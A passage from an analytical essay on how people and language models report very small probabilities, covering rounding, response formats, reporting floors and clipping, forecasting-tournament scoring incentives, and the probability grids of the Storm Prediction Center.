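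People's rounding habits are fairly stable. Giustinelli and colleagues sorted respondents into seven categories by how finely they answered, and about 80% were in the same or a neighbouring category two years later. People with more education and higher cognitive scores rounded less. About half of all respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, while about 5% did the opposite. People mostly use unrounded numbers for very small or very large chances.

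This pattern is a reason to prefer grids with narrow bands at the ends, such as the American intelligence grid, to grids with equal steps. Ten-point steps would remove distinctions between 1 and 10% that many people want to make, while keeping distinctions between 40 and 60% that fewer of them make.

A rounded answer doesn't show why the person rounded. Manski and Molinari suggest that people may round to keep communication simple, or because they have only a vague idea of the probability. A better question could draw out a more precise belief from someone who rounds for simplicity, but pressing someone with only a vague idea for a decimal would produce false precision. Giustinelli and colleagues therefore propose reading each answer as an interval whose width depends on the person's other answers. Someone who answers 5, 85, 30 and 60 to four questions about their finances appears to round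 to the nearest five near the ends of the scale and to the nearest ten in the middle. Their "5%" would mean anything from 2.5 to 7.5%, and their "30%" anything from 25 to 35%.

An answer of "50%" is especially hard to interpret. When the survey asked whether the stock market would rise over the next year, about a third of the answers were exactly 50. Some of these people presumably thought a rise and a fall equally likely, but Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin proposed in 1999 that others say "50%" to mean that they don't know. On a question about a rare catastrophe, such answers would greatly inflate the average. If 95 people out of 100 say "0.1%" and the other five say "50%" because they don't know, the average is 2.6%, about 26 times what the 95 said.

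Other researchers have conjectured that people who are unsure of a probability choose whichever of 0%, 50% and 100% is closest to the value they find most plausible. Answering this way can understate a risk. Suppose an evaluator thinks the chance of an accident is most likely close to zero, but sees a one-in-ten possibility that it is 30%. Averaging over these possibilities gives about 3%, but an evaluator following this rule would answer "0%".

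Some surveys define the numbers to prevent such misunderstandings. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 50% means an event is as likely as not and 0% means it will certainly never happen. These instructions should discourage people from using "0%" for a small risk, but they do not give people a way to say they have no idea. A separate "don't know" option would help those people more.

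Heaping at round numbers is not always a distortion, however. In *The informational content of subjective expectations for health service use*, about a quarter of respondents were certain whether they would see a dentist in the next year. Many people have regular check-ups, so a report of 100% can be sincere. A 99% cap would change these answers by only one point, but it would group people who already have an appointment with people who only think they will probably go.

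### When the researcher supplies the grid

Surveys in poorer countries often use physical objects in place of numbers, which limits answers to fixed steps. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* describes a survey on ageing in India that gave respondents ten beans and asked them to put more on a plate the more likely they thought an event was. Each bean stood for 10%, so respondents had to round to the nearest 10%. The researchers accepted this to make the task easier. *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours* describes a project that used peanuts and let respondents break one in half, which reduced the steps to five percentage points.

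In *Touching beliefs*, Maffioli and Mohanan (2018) compared a coarse response scale with a fine one in a randomised experiment. In six villages in Uttar Pradesh, 150 people answered with 20 beans, worth 5% each, and another 150 used a touchscreen slider that ran from 0 to 100%. The distributions of answers were very similar, though the slider slightly reduced the share at popular values such as 50%. People also found the slider easier, rating its difficulty at 2.3 out of 10, compared with 3.4 for the beans.

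The result suggests that limiting answers to steps of five percentage points does little harm when researchers want to know how a population's beliefs are spread over the whole scale, but it is much weaker evidence about small risks. Maffioli and Mohanan chose their sample size to test whether the average answers were within seven percentage points of each other, so they could easily have missed the difference between 0.1% and 1%. With beans, the lowest answer above zero is 5%, so someone who believes the risk is 1% must either leave the plate empty or overstate the risk fivefold. Besides being more precise than the beans, the slider also displayed the number and showed pictures that grew and shrank as people moved it.

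### Percentages and "1 in X"

The way a question is asked can greatly change the risks people state. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. For comparison, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, then asked people from the same sample again, this time having them fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The table shows the median answers.

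| Group and format | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Graduates, "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |

The graduates' median for AI was 600,000 times as high in the percentage format as in the odds format. Most of them probably thought that extinction was possible but very unlikely, and then chose a number that sounds very unlikely in the format they were given. That is a low whole number in percentages and one in many millions in odds. It is hard to believe that the typical graduate had a definite probability in mind and converted it badly.

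Other surveys with percentage answers fit this explanation. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) asked Americans in an earlier survey how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, although the median was about 15%. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, the median American estimate for extinction from any cause this century was 5%. Many people who answer "1%" may be choosing the smallest whole number above zero, which would act as a floor even though no rule requires it.

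The comparison does not show that the format alone caused the drop. Before the second set of questions, the graduates saw ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The last example may have made odds of one in several million seem normal, and the median answer for extinction was close to it. A better experiment would vary the format and the examples separately. Some people would see the lightning risk as "0.0003%" and answer in percentages, while others would see only common events and answer in odds.

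The odds format, "1 in X", can also cause mistakes. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) cites Woloshin and colleagues (2000), among others, on the danger that people take a larger X to mean a larger risk. A respondent making this mistake could write "1 in 30 million" to express alarm. Asking how many times in a million an event would happen avoids the problem, because a larger answer always means a larger risk. A belief of 0.1% would be "1,000 in a million", which needs no decimals.

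The graduates were not specialists, so the institute's comparison does not show how experts or superforecasters would have answered in odds. They probably would have shifted less, since many had already thought about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% shows that at least some of them were willing to use decimals. But wording can affect experts' answers too. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers asked AI experts about future milestones in two ways. Some questions gave a probability, such as 50%, and asked by what year the event would be that likely to have happened. Others gave a year and asked for the probability. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers to both, but the wording affected the answers to every forecasting question in the survey.

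Fixing the probability and estimating the number of years would let a team report a small risk without breaking a floor. A team that may not write "0.1%" for a constant yearly risk could write that the total risk will reach 1% in about ten years, and a reader could work out the yearly figure. The survey of AI experts is a reason for caution, though, because a team that starts by estimating years may arrive at a different belief from one that starts by estimating probabilities.

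### Why errors near zero push estimates up

Even people who neither hedge nor round can overstate small probabilities on average. A careless forecaster may go too high or too low when the right figure is 50%, but has almost no room to go too low when it is 0.1%. Baron and colleagues called this the end-of-scale effect in 2014, as Han and Budescu (2022) recount in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*. The same effect makes people understate probabilities close to 100%.

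Of three evaluators judging the same risk, one might be right, one might be five points too high, and the third might have gone five points too low but stopped at the lowest figure available.

| Right figure | Reports on a free scale | Average and median | Reports with a 1% floor | Average and median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45%, 50%, 55% | 50%, 50% | 45%, 50%, 55% | 50%, 50% |
| 2% | 0%, 2%, 7% | 3%, 2% | 1%, 2%, 7% | 3.3%, 2% |
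| 0.1% | 0%, 0.1%, 5.1% | 1.7%, 0.1% | 1%, 1%, 5.1% | 2.4%, 1% |

For a risk of 0.1%, the average on the free scale is already 17 times too high, and the floor makes it only moderately worse. The median is right on the free scale but ten times too high under the floor. Adding a floor therefore reduces accuracy much less for an institution that averages its experts' figures than for one that uses the median. The example assumes that errors are a fixed number of percentage points. If evaluators instead err by a factor of ten in either direction, their reports are 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, with an average of 0.37%. A scale based on odds might encourage people to think in such factors, but the graduates' answers suggest that it can also shift all the reports at once.

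Baron and colleagues give another reason for moderate forecasts. People who feel they lack information may move their answer towards 50% because they confuse their own confidence with the confidence that the best-informed forecast would warrant. More information should reduce this tendency, whereas the end-of-scale effect would remain as long as people make errors.

Analysts can try to correct timid forecasts afterwards. A common formula replaces the stated probability p with

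p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ],

where a value of γ above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50% and a value below 1 pulls them towards it. With γ = 2, a forecast of 10% becomes 1.2%. According to Han and Budescu, a value above 1 improved the combined forecasts of more than 2,000 people in a geopolitical tournament. The right correction varies, however. When Han and Budescu fitted γ to individual forecasts by economists surveyed by the European Central Bank, the median was about 0.9 for inflation and 0.7 for unemployment, so more than half of those forecasts needed to become less extreme.

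This kind of correction produces large errors when applied to clamped reports. With γ = 2, a report of 1% becomes about one in 10,000. That might be reasonable if the forecaster chose 1% out of timidity, but not if a floor raised the report from 0.9%. The analyst needs to know which reports the rule has changed before correcting for the forecasters' own habits.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect of a floor

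The experiments described above varied payoffs, grids and question formats. None randomly assigned some paid forecasters an explicit cap or floor while letting others state any figure. Measuring the effect of a floor requires comparing reports made under it with reports from similar people without it. Comparing them with the true probability would also attribute hedging, rounding and error to the floor. In the example of the three evaluators, the average report under the floor was 2.3 points above the right figure, but the floor accounted for only 0.6 points of that.

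A laboratory could run the comparison with events of known probability. A computer would draw a whole number from 1 to 10,000, and the event would happen if the number was no higher than a limit that participants knew. A limit of 10 gives a probability of 0.1%, and a limit of 300 gives 3%. The experimenters would assign each participant at random to one of four ways of answering:

- any figure from 0 to 100%, with decimals
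- any figure from 1 to 99%
- any figure from 1 to 99%, or the words "below 1%" or "above 99%"
- any figure from 0 to 100%, on a scale with visible marks at 1% and 99%

The marked scale matters because a floor may influence people by suggesting that 1% is a normal answer. If people with the marked scale also raised their answers to 1%, the suggestion would be the cause, not the prohibition. Half of each group would see their exact payoffs, and the other half would learn only that honesty pays best. Comparing the two halves would show whether the hedging that Danz and colleagues found extends to very small probabilities.

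With an $8 prize and the rule that Danz and colleagues used, a participant who believes the probability is 0.1% but writes "1%" loses less than a tenth of a cent on average, so participants would have almost no reason to be exact. A logarithmic score worth $100 per nat would raise that average loss to 67 cents, but an honest participant who wrote "0.1%" would lose about $690 if the event happened. The experimenters would therefore have to pay participants a large sum in advance or use smaller stakes.

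Some rounds should hide the limit and let participants estimate it from as many practice draws as they like. This would test the prediction that a floor weakens the incentive to measure small risks, since participants under a floor should then stop drawing sooner. If they do, their private estimates will also be less precise, so keeping those estimates on file cannot make up for the floor.

If each person gave one answer, a study would need about 140 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase in wrong reports from 20% to 35%. Having each person answer under two rules would make the comparison more sensitive. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, describe a similar design for comparing two forecasting formats. Their 1,147 participants answered the same two sets of questions in the first and fifth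 of several surveys, with the formats swapped the second time.

An experiment with students and random draws would not settle how professional evaluators behave, so a second stage should use experts and real events that resolve within a few months. Experts may have a stake in these events, which could distort their reports. Tsakas proposes adding a choice between two coin tosses, which could show whether this happened among the experts on the free scale.

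The most informative reports would be those for events with a probability of 3%, which people can state honestly under a 1% floor. If the floor changes only the reports of people who believe the probability is below 1%, its effect is the clamping that theory predicts. If people also report 5% instead of 3%, because they now treat 3% as close to the bottom of the scale, the floor distorts reports it was not meant to change, and a reader who knows the rule could not tell which ones.

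## What is lost when real forecasts are rounded

Without running that experiment, researchers can take forecasts that people made freely, round them, and compare the scores before and after rounding. This shows how much useful information the finer figures contained, but not how the same people would have behaved under a limit.

### Re-scoring a forecasting tournament

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) re-scored 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. Between 2011 and 2015, its volunteers answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Each year the project named its most accurate 2% "superforecasters".

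To imitate a coarse scale, Friedman and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 100% into bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three equal bins, corresponding to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, every forecast below a third becomes 16.7%. The Brier score for a 2% forecast of an event that did not happen then worsens from 0.0004 to 0.028. They averaged each group's scores on each question, so that a question with many forecasts counted no more than any other, and calculated the percentage change from rounding.

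| Scale | All forecasters: mean loss | All forecasters: median loss | Superforecasters: mean loss | Superforecasters: median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official US scale, seven unequal bands | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three equal bins | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two equal bins | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

The largest mean losses are partly due to how good the original scores were. When superforecasters are nearly certain and right, their Brier score is close to zero, so even a small increase is large in percentage terms. The median loss is a better guide to a typical question, and with three bins it is still more than seven times as large for superforecasters as for all forecasters together.

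The official scale does much less damage than seven equal bins because its bands are narrow at the ends. It turns a forecast of 2% into about 3%, while equal bins turn it into 7.1%. To make room, its bands for "likely" and "unlikely" are wider. Friedman and colleagues note that this makes most forecasts worse, even though the average loss falls. An institution that cares mainly about rare disasters should accept that trade.

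### Why a limit helps some forecasters and hurts others

The outermost of the seven equal bins is the best available evidence about floors. It covers forecasts from 0 to 14%, and rounding raises the lowest of them to 7.1%. (The top bin mirrors it.)

| Effect of rounding in the outermost bin | Brier, mean | Brier, median | Logarithmic, mean | Logarithmic, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 3.4% worse | 0.5% better | 1.1% better | 7.5% better |
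| Superforecasters | 85.8% worse | 32.2% worse | 70.4% worse | 55.0% worse |

For forecasters as a whole, rounding slightly improved the median Brier result and clearly improved the median logarithmic one. For the best forecasters, it worsened both scores, although the effect on their logarithmic scores varied too much between questions for the mean effect to be statistically significant.

Overconfidence explains the difference. If two forecasters each say "2%" about many events, 2% of the events might happen for the skilled forecaster and 6% for the overconfident one. The table shows their average penalties before and after rounding the forecasts to 7.1%.

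| Forecaster | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled: 2% happen | 0.0196, rising to 0.0222 (13% worse) | 0.098, rising to 0.125 (28% worse) |
| Overconfident: 6% happen | 0.0580, falling to 0.0565 (3% better) | 0.254, falling to 0.228 (10% better) |

Rounding moves both forecasters to the same figure, which happens to be closer to the truth for the overconfident one. The logarithmic score shows a bigger benefit because it penalizes understated risks more heavily. Friedman and colleagues probably understate that benefit. To avoid infinite penalties, they changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, which together made up 19% of the data, before calculating logarithmic scores. The unrounded forecasts therefore already had a 1% floor, and rounding still improved their scores.

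This result supports the idea that a limit can protect an institution from its experts' overconfidence. But 7.1% is a much higher floor than 1%, so the result does not show that people are overconfident when they state risks below 1%. A floor is also a crude remedy because it applies to every forecaster. If the institution knew that events one forecaster put at 2% happened 6% of the time, it could correct that person's forecasts and leave the skilled forecaster's alone. That takes a long record for each forecaster, which no evaluation team has for catastrophes.

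Training may be another remedy. Friedman and colleagues estimated how many bins each forecaster could use before finer distinctions stopped making a detectable difference. The average superforecaster could use 11.3. Among people of similar accuracy, those randomly assigned an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning could use about 0.65 more bins, and those who worked in a team could use about half a bin more. Education, numeracy and cognitive style made no clear difference once accuracy was taken into account, so an institution need not assume that only its mathematicians can handle precise figures.

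### What re-scoring cannot show

The tournament's forecasters did not work under a limit, so re-scoring their forecasts misses any effect a limit would have had on how they made them. People who can only choose between "low", "moderate" and "high" may do less research, in which case re-scoring understates the loss. A limit might also prompt overconfident people to think again, which would make the loss smaller. The volunteers had no product to release, so the data don't show how a limit changes the reports of people with a stake in the decision.

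Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not randomise the response scale. They argue that randomising it would create a new problem, because nobody can tell whether a person who answers "high confidence" means 70% or 90%. This is a good defence of re-scoring for verbal scales, but it doesn't apply to a numerical floor, where the experimenter can score whatever figure each person states.

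The data also provide little evidence about very small risks. About three quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five, and people made them an average of 76 days before the question closed. Even a scale of whole percentages has no value between 0 and 1%. Applying a 1% floor to answers on such a scale would change only the zeros, and would worsen the Brier score by 0.0001 for each zero that was right. A re-scoring study could therefore find that a 1% floor does almost no harm to accuracy simply because forecasters could not enter "0.1%".

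### Whether small losses matter

In his textbook on intelligence, Mark Lowenthal warns that numbers can convey a precision that does not exist. In a passage Friedman and colleagues quote, he asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Someone who agrees could point out that using the official scale worsens the Brier score of forecasters as a whole by less than 1%, a small loss for language everyone in an agency can use.

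In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis argues against deliberately vague figures. Some studies find no significant loss of accuracy when ordinary forecasters' figures are rounded to the nearest ten, but he thinks this is probably because those forecasts were not very accurate, which makes the loss too small to detect. A forecaster who cannot reliably tell 42% from 43% may still be right slightly more often than wrong about which is higher, and rounding would lose that information. He says rounding would help only if people had a few fixed levels of belief and everything in between was noise.

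Rounding improved forecasts in the outermost bin because it corrected a bias there. This is a counterexample to Lewis's claim that rounding should never improve a forecast with any signal in it. His argument is stronger against rounding forecasts that are already well calibrated.

Some object that a decision which depends on the difference between 10% and 12% is too fragile to take seriously. Lewis replies that such a decision justifies more work on the estimate, and that if more work is impossible, the decision-maker still does best, on average, with the unrounded figure. To avoid false precision, he suggests stating how far the estimate would be likely to move. His example is a 12% chance of famine in South Sudan, which he would expect to change by six points after another five hours of work. An evaluation team could similarly write "0.1%, but another month of testing could easily change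 this by a factor of five". Readers learn more from this than from "below 1%", and they are warned not to rely on the exact figure. Lewis accepts that a rough answer is good enough for trivial matters, such as when someone will be back from town.

Average scores can also make a loss look negligible when it isn't. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions about coin-toss events and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly, but knows nothing about the coin tosses, has an average Brier score of about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses, gets a better average of about 0.10. On such a test, a rule that erased all skill at forecasting rare events would barely change the average score.

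Precision is hard to measure in a set of forecasts. The number of bins that Friedman and colleagues estimate depends partly on how many forecasts a person made, because a longer record makes smaller losses of accuracy detectable. Equal bins also work poorly for small risks. Moving from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds by about ten, as does moving from 50% to 91%, yet 0.1% and 1% fall into the same bin even when there are fifty bins. A better test for rare events would round the odds instead of the percentages.

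Rounding can also improve a short record by luck. If an event happens, a forecast of 75% scores better after rounding to 80%. Repeatedly adding random noise to the forecasts gives smoother results, but they are easy to misread. Suppose someone says 50% about every toss of a fair coin. If noise turns half of these forecasts into 40% and half into 60%, the average logarithmic score falls from −0.693 to −0.714, although the person never knew anything about any particular toss. A fall in the score therefore does not prove that the original digits were informative. It has to be compared with the fall expected for a forecaster of known precision.

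### Limits and incentives on forecasting platforms

Forecasting websites choose their limits mainly to suit their scoring rules. On Metaculus, limits of 0.1% and 99.9% keep the logarithmic score finite. The worst score is still −897, which cancels out about 53 scores at the November 2023 median of +17. Lowering the floor a hundredfold, to 0.001%, would lower the worst score only to about −1,560. The site therefore needs some floor, but it could be lower than 0.1%.

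For questions about quantities, such as a future price, Metaculus uses a gentler method. It adds a small constant to the density of every forecast, which keeps the density from being near zero anywhere in the range. This prevents extreme penalties without giving all unlikely outcomes the same figure.

Good Judgment Open, a public site run by the Good Judgment Project's successor, and other sites on the Cultivate Labs platform accepted only whole percentages when Sempere and Lawsen examined them in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021). Anyone there who thought a risk was 0.1% had to choose between 0 and 1%. The sites used a version of the Brier score, which is never infinite, even when an event forecast at 0% happens.

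The scoring on these sites distorted reports far more than rounding did. If a question closed early because the event had happened, the site averaged a forecaster's score only over the days until then. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event with a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, on a question that otherwise runs for a year. If the event happens, the forecast for those two weeks determines the whole score. If it doesn't, the same forecast counts for only 2 weeks out of 52. A forecaster who reports p at first and 0% afterwards expects a penalty of

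0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

which is smallest when p is about 74%. The forecaster believes 10% but scores best with 74%. Forecasts about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office showed a similar pattern, with high early figures, though Sempere and Lawsen doubt that people were doing this deliberately. Metaculus avoids the problem by counting the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date as a score of zero.

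Prizes for the top few places also give forecasters a reason to misstate their probabilities, even when the underlying score is proper. In a simulated contest with five questions and 30 other players, Sempere and Lawsen found that a perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time by distorting two of the forecasts.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) explains which contestants exaggerate and which do the opposite. Suppose one contestant knows that an event has a 10% chance, while her rival has no idea and believes 50%. If both report honestly, he wins only when the event happens, which is 10% of the time. Weak contestants have little to lose from a gamble, so in equilibrium he picks 0 or 100% at random while she says 0%, and his chance of winning triples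 to 30%.

A strong contestant in a long contest has the opposite incentive. Only a very unlikely run of results could beat her, so she wants to protect her lead. If there are at least 32 events, each with a true chance of 10% or 90%, and her rivals stay close to 50%, she is more likely to win by reporting 30% and 70% than by reporting anything near her real beliefs. Monroe and colleagues show that this incentive remains as the number of events grows. They also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if each is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and both have a real chance of winning.

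Caps and floors wouldn't fix these contests, because a gambler who can't report 0% or 100% can report 0.1% or 99.9% with almost the same effect, and the leader's reports of 30% and 70% are well inside any plausible limit. Paying people by score instead of rank would do more.

### Clipping the forecasts of AI models

Developers who train language models to forecast also use caps and floors, which they usually call clipping. The simplest reason is mathematical. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) clips forecasts at one in a million before converting them into log-odds, which are infinite at 0 and 100%. This limit is too low to matter for most purposes.

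Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) use a much higher floor in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, clipping every probability to between 0.1% and 99.9%. They trained copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, rewarding each copy with a different proper score, and tested them on 965 other questions. Clipping keeps the worst logarithmic score at −6.9, just above the −8 that a model receives for an unreadable answer. They point out that it also reduces the penalty for overconfidence about unlikely events.

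They measured calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bins and averaging the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency.

| Reward used in training | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.0 points |
| Logarithmic | 4.3 points |
| Brier | 5.7 points |
| Spherical | 5.4 points |
| Beta score weighted towards low probabilities | 4.5 points |
| Beta score weighted towards 50% | 9.5 points |

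In theory, all five scores give the best expected result for honest probabilities, but the one that gives the least weight to the ends of the scale produced by far the worst calibration. The gap between the logarithmic and Brier rewards is less certain. Over three further training runs, it averaged about two points in the same direction, but the worst logarithmic run was no better than the best Brier run.

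Turtel and colleagues clipped all the models' forecasts alike, so these figures show the effect of training, not of clipping. The measure could hardly detect the clip anyway, because moving a forecast from 0 to 0.1% changes the average gap by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Future-as-Label* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, likewise found that training on real outcomes halved a smaller model's calibration error, but it compared the trained model with the untrained one.

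Clipping a training reward has a drawback that calibration scores may not reveal. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a clipped logarithmic reward to train models to state how confident they are in their answers. All confidence levels beyond the clip earn the same reward, so the model does not learn to distinguish them. Scoring theory predicts the same for people who report probabilities under a floor.

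Clipping also doesn't stop the logarithmic score from favouring wrong answers, which it can do when combined with a bonus for correctness. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) considers models that earn such a bonus as well as a score for their stated confidence. With a bonus of 1 and a logarithmic score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns −0.19 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0, so the model would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong. Clipping barely changes either figure. With the Brier score, the average reward is the square of the chance of being right, so answers that are more likely to be right always earn more.

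Clipping the scores used in a test tends to make weaker models look better than they are, much as coarse bins do for overconfident people. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) tests how well models predict the next part of a mathematical text. Its main score raises any probability below about 13.5% for a word or word fragment to 13.5%. Without that floor, the small model GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts appeared worse than useless, probably because a few confident mistakes dominated the average. The floor is reasonable if occasional blunders don't matter, but in risk assessment they may matter most.

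There is a better argument for clipping when some outcomes are recorded wrongly. Automated systems that look up outcomes get 1 to 5% of questions wrong, according to a study that Paleka and colleagues cite. They show that, if 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly and true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the best clip for the logarithmic score is at about 2 and 98%. With 5% errors, it is at about 9 and 91%. But these clips improve the score by only 0.0002 and 0.005 nats, respectively, and they only help to predict what will be recorded. With a 1% error rate, an event with a true chance of 0.1% has a 1.1% chance of being recorded as having happened. An institution that wants to know the real risk should correct its records instead of raising its forecasts.

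When a model is badly overconfident, rescaling its forecasts works much better than clipping them. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked models whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. A DeepSeek model answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from always stating the overall completion rate. Clipping its answers to between 1% and 99% would have lowered its score by less than 0.005. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated probabilities to past outcomes, lowered it to 0.148.

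Unlike clipping, rescaling also keeps forecasts in order. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), Platt scaling cut the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4 from 10.4 to 3.4 points without changing how well its forecasts separated events that happened from those that did not.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) improved its Brier scores by moving its forecasts towards 0 and 100%, the opposite of what a cap does. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20 and 40% or between 60 and 80%. But when *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) multiplied the log-odds of its forecasts by a fixed 1.73, which turns 20% into about 8%, the Brier score became 1.7% worse. Training can also make it necessary to move forecasts away from 0 and 100%, since *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that rewarding models for outcomes can eventually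 drive their forecasts close to those extremes. A developer can find the right correction for a particular model only by comparing its unclipped forecasts with what happened.

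## What the records of weather services, intelligence agencies and banks show

Weather services, intelligence agencies and banks have worked under reporting limits for years, and outsiders can compare their probabilities with what happened. They differ in what a forecaster gains from reporting a convenient probability. A government weather forecaster gains very little, but a commercial broadcaster may please its viewers, an intelligence analyst may avoid blame, and a bank that understates the risk of its loans can hold less capital.

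### Storm outlooks on a grid

The Storm Prediction Center, a branch of the US National Weather Service, publishes maps of the chance of severe weather within 25 miles of any point. Forecasters draw contour lines, and each line must carry one of a few permitted values. *SPC Convective Outlooks*, the center's guide, updated in March 2026, gives the current lists.

| Forecast | Permitted values |
|---|---|
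| Tornadoes, days 1 and 2 | 2, 5, 10, 15, 30, 45 and 60% |
| Damaging wind, days 1 and 2 | 5, 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90% |
| Large hail, days 1 and 2 | 5, 15, 30, 45 and 60% |
| All severe weather, day 3 | 5, 15, 30, 45 and 60% |
| All severe weather, days 4 to 8 | 15 and 30% |

The list for tornadoes starts lower because tornadoes are rarer. Even in the most tornado-prone parts of the country, the usual daily chance of one peaks at slightly above 2%. If the lowest permitted value were 5%, forecasters could not mark a day with twice that peak risk.

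Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher, in *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks*, checked 2,922 same-day outlooks from 2009 to 2016 and several years of outlooks for the next two days. They first took each contour at face value, so any place between the 5% and 10% lines counted as 5%. Same-day hail and wind forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, except for the rare 60% wind forecasts, which were too high. Tornado forecasts were too low, with tornadoes occurring more than 10% of the time where the map showed 5%.

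The map's labelling probably explains much of that gap. A place just outside the 10% line is labelled "5%" even if the forecaster thinks the risk there is 9%. The label therefore means something like "5% or more", but a reader can easily mistake it for an estimate of 5%.

To find out how much information is lost to the grid, Herman and colleagues interpolated between the contours so that the probability rose smoothly from one line to the next. They measured accuracy with the Brier skill score, the proportion by which a forecast improves on the Brier score from always stating the usual frequency for that place and date. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one only as accurate as the usual frequency scores 0.

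| Forecast | Skill with permitted values only | Skill with values filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes, day 1 | 0.049 | 0.059 |
| Hail, day 1 | 0.076 | 0.096 |
| Wind, day 1 | 0.093 | 0.130 |
| All severe weather, day 2 | 0.055 | 0.066 |
| All severe weather, day 3 | 0.028 | 0.040 |

All five improvements were statistically significant. The second method also used a finer map, but that did not cause the gain. In forecasts with only one permitted value, and therefore nothing to fill in, the skill score changed by at most 0.001.

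Filling in values can only raise a probability. This brought the tornado forecasts closer to the observed frequencies but made the same-day hail and wind forecasts too high. The skill scores for hail and wind rose anyway, so the gain in resolution must have outweighed the loss of calibration. An institution that judged the grid by calibration alone would have missed this benefit. Still, a computer program produced the filled-in values, and nobody asked the forecasters what they believed about each place.

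The center converts its probabilities into five risk categories, from "marginal" to "high", and Herman and colleagues note that forecasters may also change a probability to fit the category they have in mind. Under the current rules, a 10% chance of tornadoes normally means a "slight" risk and 15% an "enhanced" one. A forecaster who believes the chance is 12% but thinks the day deserves "enhanced" has a reason to draw the 15% line. Such adjustments could produce bunching even among forecasters with no money at stake.

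### Loosening the limit for the worst storms

The grid was most restrictive for the most dangerous events. For strong tornadoes, very large hail and extreme winds, the only probability forecasters could draw was 10%. A forecaster who believed the chance of a strong tornado was 4% had to either draw the 10% line or leave the map blank. Counting a blank as zero, Herman and colleagues found skill scores of 0.028 for strong tornadoes, 0.008 for very large hail and −0.001 for extreme winds. These events are hard to forecast whatever probabilities are allowed, but forecasters could hardly have matched the events' usual frequencies with only 0 and 10% to choose from.

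In January 2026 the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-11* announced that the center would add further values, starting with 2% and 4%. It also added 75% and 90% to the list for ordinary damaging wind, which had stopped at 60%. The service said the reason was that forecasters had no way to mark days when they expected especially violent weather. Forecasters now also state the likely intensity of any storms, separately from the probability that storms will occur.

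The center kept its simple maps and, under the same notice, distributes data files with continuous probabilities alongside them. The public can look at a few coloured areas, while an electricity company can use the finer figures in its own calculations. An AI developer could similarly print a risk category in its public summary and the underlying estimate in an appendix.

For days 4 to 8, the lowest probability the center reports is 15%. When no area reaches it, forecasters write "potential too low" if a chance of 15% or more appears highly unlikely, or "predictability too low" if severe storms are possible but the forecasters cannot say where or whether they will occur. These labels are more useful than a bare "below 15%", which would not distinguish the two situations.

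### Hurricane formation in steps of ten points

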